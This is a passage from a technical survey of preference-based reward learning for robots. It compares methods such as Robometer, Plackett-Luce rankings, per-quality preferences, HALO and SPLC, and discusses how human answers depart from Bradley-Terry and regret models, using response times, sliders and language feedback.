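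RoboReward, the strongest competing model, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so most of Robometer's lead came from its own larger dataset. Fine-tuning on a collection of robot failures raised Robometer's tau on that collection from 0.44 to 0.80, while the original Qwen3-VL reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning.

These scores measure agreement with labels, but Liang and colleagues also measured task success on physical robots. They started with a pretrained policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts at a task. After up to 45 minutes of reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 85% of attempts with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, the rates were 70% and 20%. Each result comes from 20 trials, so luck could explain some of the first difference (17 successes against 11), but it is a much less likely explanation for the second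 (14 against 4). Robometer also helped on a kind of arm absent from its training data, where policies trained on a mixture of good and bad demonstrations succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative reward.

The rules do not cover differences of taste. Two equally successful demonstrations of the same task never form a pair, so if cup paths A and B both reach the table, there is no comparison to show which is better. The model also uses only a sample of frames, so it can miss important events in a long task, and it cannot detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

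### Rankings against pairs

Robometer learns from pairs, but a vision-language model can also rank several images in one call. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested whether such rankings work better than pairs. A simulated arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supplied all the preferences, comparing still images rather than whole trajectories.

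After a warm-up without queries, each run had 182 rounds with four queries each. One method fitted the Plackett-Luce likelihood to rankings of three, four or five images, and another split the same rankings into pairs. A third asked for plain comparisons. The fourth, an earlier method called RL-VLM-F, had the model describe the two images in one call and choose between them in a second. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts over five runs, as measured by the simulator:

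| Method | Model calls per run | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparisons | 728 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Comparisons with descriptions (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Plackett-Luce, rankings of 3, 4, 5 | 728 | 74, 86, 81 | 40, 48, 54 | 22, 41, 26 |
| Split rankings of 3, 4, 5 | 728 | 83, 84, 89 | 44, 52, 47 | 36, 45, 7 |
| The simulator's own reward | 0 | 86 | 100 | 88 |

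Rankings did not clearly outperform comparisons. A ranking method had the highest average success rate for the door and the button, and a comparison method had the highest for the drawer. But there were six ranking methods and only two comparison methods, so picking the best of each favours rankings. On average, the ranking methods succeeded 83%, 48% and 30% of the time on the three tasks, and the comparison methods 91%, 39% and 33%. For the door, every average had a standard error of more than 13 percentage points, so chance could explain these differences.

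Keeping the full ranking likelihood didn't clearly help either. Only one of the nine tests against split rankings appeared significant (26% against 7% for the button), and it was no longer significant after Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. With five runs per method, the tests could easily have missed a modest difference. Zhu and colleagues' formulas also predict only a small loss from splitting short rankings.

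Rankings use more images than the number of calls suggests. With five images per call, a run sends the model 3,640 images, against 1,456 for plain comparisons. Each answer can also carry up to 6.9 bits instead of 1, so rankings had a large advantage in principle. One possible reason they gained so little is that the prompt demanded a complete order "even if differences are subtle". The images were a random sample of the arm's experience, so many were probably almost identical, and an answer about two such images is little better than chance. In RL-VLM-F, the model could answer that there was no meaningful difference.

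Katkuri and colleagues also tried a version with far fewer calls, 182 in total, that used one ranking of three images per round. Success on the drawer task averaged 49%, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%. They repeated three of those runs, which had averaged 27%, with images chosen to show different stages of the task, and success rose to 93%. This effect is much larger than any difference between rankings and comparisons on that task, but it comes from only three runs.

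The vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, needed a lot of help. The researchers tried several camera positions and made the robot transparent so that it would not block the view. Scenes with grasping were especially difficult. The prompts also specified what to look at, such as the angle of the door or how much of the button's shaft was visible, so the model was mostly estimating a physical quantity that the researchers had chosen. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in a preliminary test.

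### Separate answers for separate qualities

People often care about several qualities of a robot's behavior. Suppose one video shows a robot picking up toast with its gripper, and another shows a robot using a spatula but dropping the toast. To say which is better overall, an annotator has to weigh hygiene against carefulness. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators instead compared the two videos on each quality separately.

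The reward network takes a video and the name of a quality, such as "speed", and outputs a score. It is trained on people's answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. For the cup, it would learn one score for speed and another for clearance. These scores are the features in the weighted sum, but the network does not learn the weights, which set how much each feature matters.

The policy learns by imitating recorded attempts, both good and bad, with each attempt's scores included in its instruction. When running the robot, a user requests high scores, and the policy produces motions like those that received such scores in the data. This policy should be less likely to exploit errors in the scores than one trained to maximize reward, provided that the user requests scores similar to those in the data.

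Torne and colleagues tested the method on a physical Franka arm. People supplied all the preferences, and the measure was task success over 20 attempts:

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with successful attempts added | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| One overall preference, similar number of answers | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
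| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The cube task favours the new method by design, because users cannot request a particular bowl by giving an overall preference. Without that task, the averages are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.73, so the new method keeps its advantage.

In one simulated task, the robot had to put two objects in the right boxes in the right order. A policy that used the separate scores only to decide how strongly to imitate each attempt succeeded 18% of the time. A policy that received one overall score as input succeeded 79% of the time, and the full method succeeded 84% of the time. In this task, giving the policy the score as input mattered far more than having several scores.

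In a second simulated task, separate scores made a clear difference. The recorded attempts included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left-hand peg, but only slow ones on the right-hand peg. With separate scores for speed and choice of peg, the policy could combine speed with the right-hand placement, which took it about 253 time steps, compared with about 392 for a policy that learned from a similar number of overall preferences.

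For the toast task, annotators watched 295 pairs of videos and gave 1,477 answers, using 41 different descriptions of quality. Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall preference because annotators gave about five answers per viewing, so each pair took about 2.7 times as long as it would for one overall preference. Only the toast task fully tests the idea of letting people name the qualities themselves, since the paper's appendix lists fixed qualities for the other three physical tasks.

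### Rankings that nobody gave

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a navigation method for a wheeled robot that steers by camera. Its reward is based on people's judgments of single moments instead of whole videos. Annotators looked at images from recorded drives and answered yes or no to five questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or driving badly.

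A formula then turned these answers into a ranking of possible commands, each consisting of a speed and a turning rate. The score for a speed v falls with its distance from the speed v* that the human driver chose:

score(v) ∝ exp(−|v − v*| / τ)

Turning rates have a score of the same form, and commands are ranked by the product of the two scores. The yes-or-no answers set τ. If they favour one direction, τ is small enough to give commands in that direction at least 95% of the total. If they favour neither, τ is large and the scores are nearly equal. When the annotator reports danger, a slower command with a sharp turn replaces the driver's own as the reference.

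A formula ranked the commands, and the reward network fits these rankings with the Plackett-Luce likelihood. In the Plackett-Luce model, differences in return come from how often a respondent reverses two options. A formula never reverses them by accident, so the fitted differences are weak evidence of how strongly anyone prefers one command to another. The likelihood takes less computation than splitting each ranking into pairs, because it adds far fewer terms to the loss. The driving tests did not compare the Plackett-Luce loss with a pairwise loss.

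Seneviratne and colleagues ran each method ten times in each of three places with a physical Clearpath Husky. Success meant reaching the goal without a collision:

| Method | Crosswalk | Pavement in low light | Corridor with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, IQL algorithm | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Hand-written reward, IQL algorithm | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| HALO reward, TD3-BC algorithm | 10% | 70% | 10% |
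| Classical planner | 80% | 100% | 0% |

IQL and TD3-BC both learn a policy from recorded data. The hand-written reward and the classical planner used a laser scanner, which did not detect the glass. With the same algorithm, HALO's reward did much better than the hand-written one, but the two rows for HALO show that a good reward does not guarantee a good policy. The reward also depends only on the current image. The robot sometimes steered around an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view.

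### Replacing people's answers with a machine's

Shankar and colleagues' participants needed about 44 seconds per comparison. At that pace, a person would need about nine hours to answer the 728 queries in one of Katkuri and colleagues' runs. Rules and vision-language models make it practical to answer that many queries, but their answers are useful only if they reflect what people want.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, compared rewards learned from a rule's preferences with rewards learned from human ones. A simulated robot had to cross an area with six moving pedestrians. The rule labelled 2,000 pairs of short segments. A segment without a collision beat one with a collision, and otherwise the segment with more progress towards the goal won, with a small adjustment for coming too close to people. In 500 tests with each of three learning algorithms, the success rates were:

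| Algorithm | Preferences from the rule | Preferences from people |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| CQL | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| TD3-BC | 90.6% | 62.2% |

The difference for IQL could be due to chance, but the other two are large. However, success in this test means reaching the goal without a collision, which is almost exactly what the rule rewards. Human annotators may also have cared about other things, such as whether the robot cut through a group of friends. Chen and colleagues did not ask people which robot's behaviour they preferred, and they gave a demonstration with a physical robot but did not report success rates for it.

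A rule can also change its meaning when a learner turns it into a reward. The SPLC rule always puts avoiding a collision first, however much progress is lost. It labels a pair 90% to 10% when only one option avoids a collision, and about 70% to 30% when the options differ only in progress. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the differences in return that best fit these labels are 2.2 and 0.85. Three advantages in progress would therefore outweigh a collision, contrary to the rule.

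The evidence for all five systems is as follows:

| Work | Source of the preferences | Physical robot | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues (Robometer) | Rules applied to recorded attempts | Yes | Agreement with labels, and task success |
| Katkuri and colleagues | A vision-language model | No | Task success |
| Torne and colleagues | People | Yes | Task success |
| Seneviratne and colleagues (HALO) | A formula based on people's driving and yes-or-no answers | Yes | Task success, and closeness to a human driver's path |
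| Chen and colleagues (SPLC) | A rule | Demonstration only | Task success in simulation |

Task success is a stronger test than agreement with labels, because it can reveal a reward that the policy has learned to exploit. But it mostly leaves out the preferences that are hardest to write down, such as how close a robot should pass to someone in a corridor. The right distance depends on the person, whereas whether a drawer is open has a correct answer. A single rule or model gives one answer for everyone, so methods for finding groups with different preferences would have no disagreement to work with.

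Consistent errors are also more dangerous than random ones, which tend to cancel out over thousands of answers. If a vision-language model consistently overestimates how far a drawer is open when the arm blocks the view, training on more answers only makes the reward network reproduce that error more precisely. The policy can then get a high reward by blocking the view. In the 2017 loop, people could notice and correct such behaviour because they kept judging new clips. A vision-language model that made the original error would probably misjudge the new clips too, so someone still needs to watch the trained robot.

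## How human answers depart from the models

Nearly every method for learning a robot's reward treats each answer as a noisy measurement of one fixed return and assumes that errors in different answers are independent. The assumption of a single return fails when several people want different things. Even one person with stable preferences can violate these assumptions, by judging something other than the return or by making errors that repeat instead of cancelling out.

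### Judging the outcome or the decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people who watch short clips compare regret instead of return. In bandit problems, regret measures the learner's losses. Here it measures how far the steps in a segment fell short of the best available ones. If each action always has the same effect in a given state,

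regret = V(start) − (return + V(end))

where V is the highest return the robot could still earn from a state. The chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

Suppose every step costs 1 point until the cup reaches the table. Two clips both start with the cup five steps away. In one, the arm moves it two steps closer, and in the other, two steps further away:

| Clip | Return | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
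|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the table | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the table | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The returns are equal, so the return model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance, which seems much closer to what a person would do. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, provided actions have fixed effects. The choice of model therefore matters most for short clips from the middle of a run, like those in the 2017 loop. Regret is the negative of the summed advantages, so Contrastive Preference Learning already assumes the regret model.

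Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always reveal which actions are best, even if the respondent never errs. The best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments contain exactly the best actions. Error-free answers based on return don't always reveal the best actions. In the earlier choice between a risky fast delivery and a mediocre slow one, someone who compares returns gives the same answers whether or not the gamble is worthwhile. If the gamble is worthwhile, someone who compares regret prefers both the perfect and the spilled fast delivery to the slow one. If it isn't, they prefer the slow delivery to both.

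That would settle the question only if people prefer a spilled cup to a mediocre delivery because the risk was sensible. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the interface influence which they judge.

To test the models on people, the researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost a point or two. The instructions expressed points as dollars. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

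The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Over 1,812 answers, the difference is strong evidence that the regret model fits better than the return model, but neither predicts single answers well. Some of the remaining loss comes from answers of "same", for which the loss is at least 0.69 whatever the prediction.

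When trained on about 18 to 91 answers, the regret model also learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model's did. With 181 or more answers, both models' rewards always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the data to help the return model, which performed worse than random driving without it.

Using regret on a robot is harder, because the learner needs V for every reward it considers. Knox and colleagues prepare a set of policies in advance and record each policy's expected feature totals from every state. Multiplying these totals by a candidate set of weights gives each policy's value, and the learner uses roughly the highest value as its estimate of V. This works on a grid, but preparing a good set of policies for an arm with many joints would take much more computation. The model also assumes that respondents can recognise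 the best action, which beginners may be unable to do.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by return. The learner then learns an advantage and treats it as a reward. For the cup, it would learn 0 for a step towards the table and −2 for a step away, instead of −1 for every step. A robot that always took the highest-scoring action would still reach the table. But if someone moved the table, a robot using these scores would take the cup to the old place, while a reward of −1 per step until delivery would still be correct.

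### Simulated respondents with human faults

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test how well algorithms cope with imperfect answers. Its respondents are programs that know the true reward, and each has one fault. Suppose two clips last ten steps each. In the first, the robot earns 0.6 per step for five steps and then stalls, for a return of 3. In the second, it stalls for five steps and then earns 0.5 per step, for a return of 2.5. The programs answer as follows:

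| Respondent | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the higher return | First clip |
| Random errors | Follows the Bradley-Terry model | First clip, 62% of the time |
| Mistakes | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | First clip, 90% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it | Second clip (2.05 against 1.45) |
| Ties | Answers "about equal" if the returns are close | "About equal", if the threshold is above 0.5 |
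| Skips | Gives no answer if both returns are low | No answer, if the threshold is above 3 |

The two kinds of random fault lead to different error rates when one clip is clearly better. If the clips' returns differed by 5, the Bradley-Terry respondent would choose the worse clip 0.7% of the time, and the mistake-prone one would do so 10% of the time. Only the short-sighted respondent makes systematic errors, giving the same wrong answer however often the learner repeats the query.

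The researchers tested PEBBLE, which three of them had helped to develop, and PrefPPO, their updated version of the 2017 method. They used two simulated walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better in most cases, especially on the arm tasks. Both algorithms learned well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the mistake-prone and Bradley-Terry respondents. The poor results with the Bradley-Terry respondents are striking because both algorithms fit their rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula. Evidently, the right noise model is not enough when the answers are limited and a policy then has to learn from the fitted reward. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less certain answers, did not help with wrong labels.

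On the four-legged walking task, the simulated respondents that declared ties or skipped queries were more useful than the oracle, which had to pick a winner every time. Lee and colleagues also found that choosing pairs for which the reward networks' predictions were uncertain led to higher returns on this task than choosing pairs at random, even though it produced more ties. However, people might mind being asked such hard questions, which the simulation doesn't account for.

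The benchmark adds one fault at a time to an otherwise perfect respondent, but a real person might be short-sighted, make mistakes and change their standards all in the same session.

### Programs in place of people

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, claim that most robotics research on reinforcement learning from preferences uses an oracle instead of people because people cost too much. They add that human answers mainly appear in qualitative demonstrations, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. They support this with four citations rather than a count of studies, but many experiments fit the description, including those with PREC's 30 scripted users and the tests of Dueling Posterior Sampling.

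Testing with an oracle can make a method look better or worse than it is. Methods such as SeqRank and LiRE benefit from its error-free answers, but other learners lose information because they infer the strength of a preference from noise in the answers.

User studies show that people can teach a robot a simple reward in one session with tens of queries, and that they can notice when one method of choosing queries produces better behaviour than another. The studies provide weaker evidence about how accurate the learned reward is. Researchers need to know the true reward to measure the error, so they usually assign one to participants, as in *CRED* and the van study. When participants follow their own preferences, as in the study with the banana and the shelves, researchers can only check whether the learner predicts further answers or whether people like the result.

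Human answers can come partly from an oracle. *Residual Reward Models* discouraged ties, so volunteers could rely on the displayed return when they were unsure.

Replacing people with an oracle can also hide human errors that nobody anticipated. Zhu and colleagues studied drivers who supervise a simulated car and take over when it errs. A learner can treat each takeover as a comparison, in which the segment that led to it is worse than one the driver left alone. But the drivers sometimes reacted too late, or waited to see whether the car would recover. If someone takes over just before the car hits a tree, the learner may learn to avoid trees without learning to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked the drivers afterwards how much error they had tolerated, and counted a segment with a takeover as worse only than uninterrupted segments from periods when the driver was at least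 as alert.

### Time and consistency

Answer times vary so much between studies that they are of little use for comparing types of query. A comparison took a few seconds in the 2017 experiments but most of a minute in Shankar and colleagues' study. The "Asking Easy Questions" study used only comparisons, and the user studies by Myers and colleagues used only rankings.

This evidence lacks a controlled comparison in which the same people compare, select and rank the same robot motions. Researchers would need to time every answer and repeat some queries to see whether people contradict themselves. If people rush the lower places in a ranking, a learner that fits the full Plackett-Luce likelihood will give those places too much weight, and rankings will provide less evidence than the earlier estimates suggest.

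### Response time as a sign of strength

A computer can record response times without extra effort from the respondent. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites psychological research which found that people answer faster when their preference is stronger.

The drift-diffusion model describes a decision as a random walk between two boundaries, one for each option. The walk drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the difference in return, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. As *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out, the model reduces to the logit model if the times are ignored. For pairs, that is Bradley-Terry. If someone takes 5 seconds on average to choose between equally good paths, the model predicts:

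| Difference in return | Chance of picking the worse path | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 s |
| 1 | 27% | 4.6 s |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.0 s |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.0 s |

Response times are most useful when choices are least informative. Choices alone can distinguish a difference of 5 from a difference of 10 only if someone makes a mistake, and it takes about 450 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With response times, about ten answers would usually be enough if the model were exactly right. The 2024 bandit paper similarly found that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong.

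Response times also make the weights easier to fit, because the learner can use linear regression. The better path's chance of being chosen, minus one half and divided by the average response time, is proportional to the difference in return. It is 0.05 per second for a difference of 1, 0.25 for 5 and 0.5 for 10. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same property for a model that adapts to new types of people from examples, without retraining. The paper proves that such a model cannot always adapt to unseen rewards from choices alone, but can if it also receives response times.

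Real response times are less regular than the models assume. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that they often correlate with the value differences a model learns from comparisons alone, but warns that the relationship is complex. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a loss designed to keep small errors in the estimated response-time model from biasing the learned reward.

Robot clips probably make response times harder to interpret. Someone may decide halfway through a five-second clip, or spend most of the time working out what the arm is doing. A slow answer can also mean that the person was distracted. A learner would need to account for at least clip length and each person's usual speed.

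### Sliders and sentences

Another way to learn the strength of a preference is to ask for it. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people move a slider towards the trajectory they prefer, and move it further if their preference is stronger. Bıyık represents the answer as a number from −1 to 1.

Suppose someone reserves the end of the slider for the largest difference among the three cup paths. With the weights (1, 2), A's advantage over B is half of that difference, so they set the slider to 0.5. With (1, 10), they set it to 0.9. One error-free slider answer can therefore distinguish two sets of weights that an error-free ranking of the same paths cannot. But people may use a slider as inconsistently as they use a rating scale. Wilde and colleagues include a probability model of how people use the slider. They report that the slider improved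 learning in simulation and appeared to improve it in two user studies.

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) show people one trajectory at a time and ask how to improve it. Someone might answer "move farther from the stove". The researchers train two networks to turn trajectories and sentences into vectors, so that adding a sentence's vector to a trajectory's vector gives the vector of an imagined, improved trajectory.

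Suppose the vectors are the cup features, and the robot shows path C, which is slow and passes close to obstacles. The person says "keep farther away", which turns C into A, so the learner infers that the person prefers A to C. The person could also have said "go faster", which would have turned C into B, so the learner infers that the person probably prefers A to B as well. The learner would get the same two constraints if the person selected A from all three paths, but here the person has watched only one.

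In two simulated arm tasks, the networks correctly matched a sentence to the direction of a change 85% and 83% of the time. In a user study with a physical robot, learning from language had a 23.9% higher subjective score than learning from comparisons and was 11.3% more time-efficient. The time saving is small given that people watched one trajectory per query instead of two, perhaps because giving a sentence takes longer than making a choice. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, later chose the trajectories actively instead of at random, which raised subjective scores by 8.3% on average.

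### Adding reasons to a comparison

A reason for a preference can help with credit assignment because it indicates what to look for in a clip. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people add an optional written explanation to each comparison. A language model identifies which features the person mentioned, whether the person approved of each, and whether each was high or low. If someone liked how far the robot stayed from people, the learner finds the part of the preferred clip where that distance was greatest and raises the reward there.

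Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use fixed tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They trained a network on 350 annotated comparisons of simulated off-road drives to predict both the preferred clip and the tags. They also tested a penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes in reward between consecutive steps, which needs no extra input from the respondent.

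The policy then learned from the programmed task reward plus the learned reward, multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators judged the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them:

| Reward model trained with | Success (weight 0.1) | Success (weight 0.2) | Preferred by annotators (0.1) | Preferred by annotators (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
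| Comparisons and tags | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Tags helped a great deal compared with using comparisons alone. But the penalty alone beat the tags alone on both measures at both weights, and adding tags to the penalty raised the success rate only at the smaller weight. Combining them most clearly improved distance from obstacles, where the full method had the highest average at both weights. With so few annotators, small differences in their preferences mean little. Anyone planning to collect tags could try the penalty first, since it takes less work.
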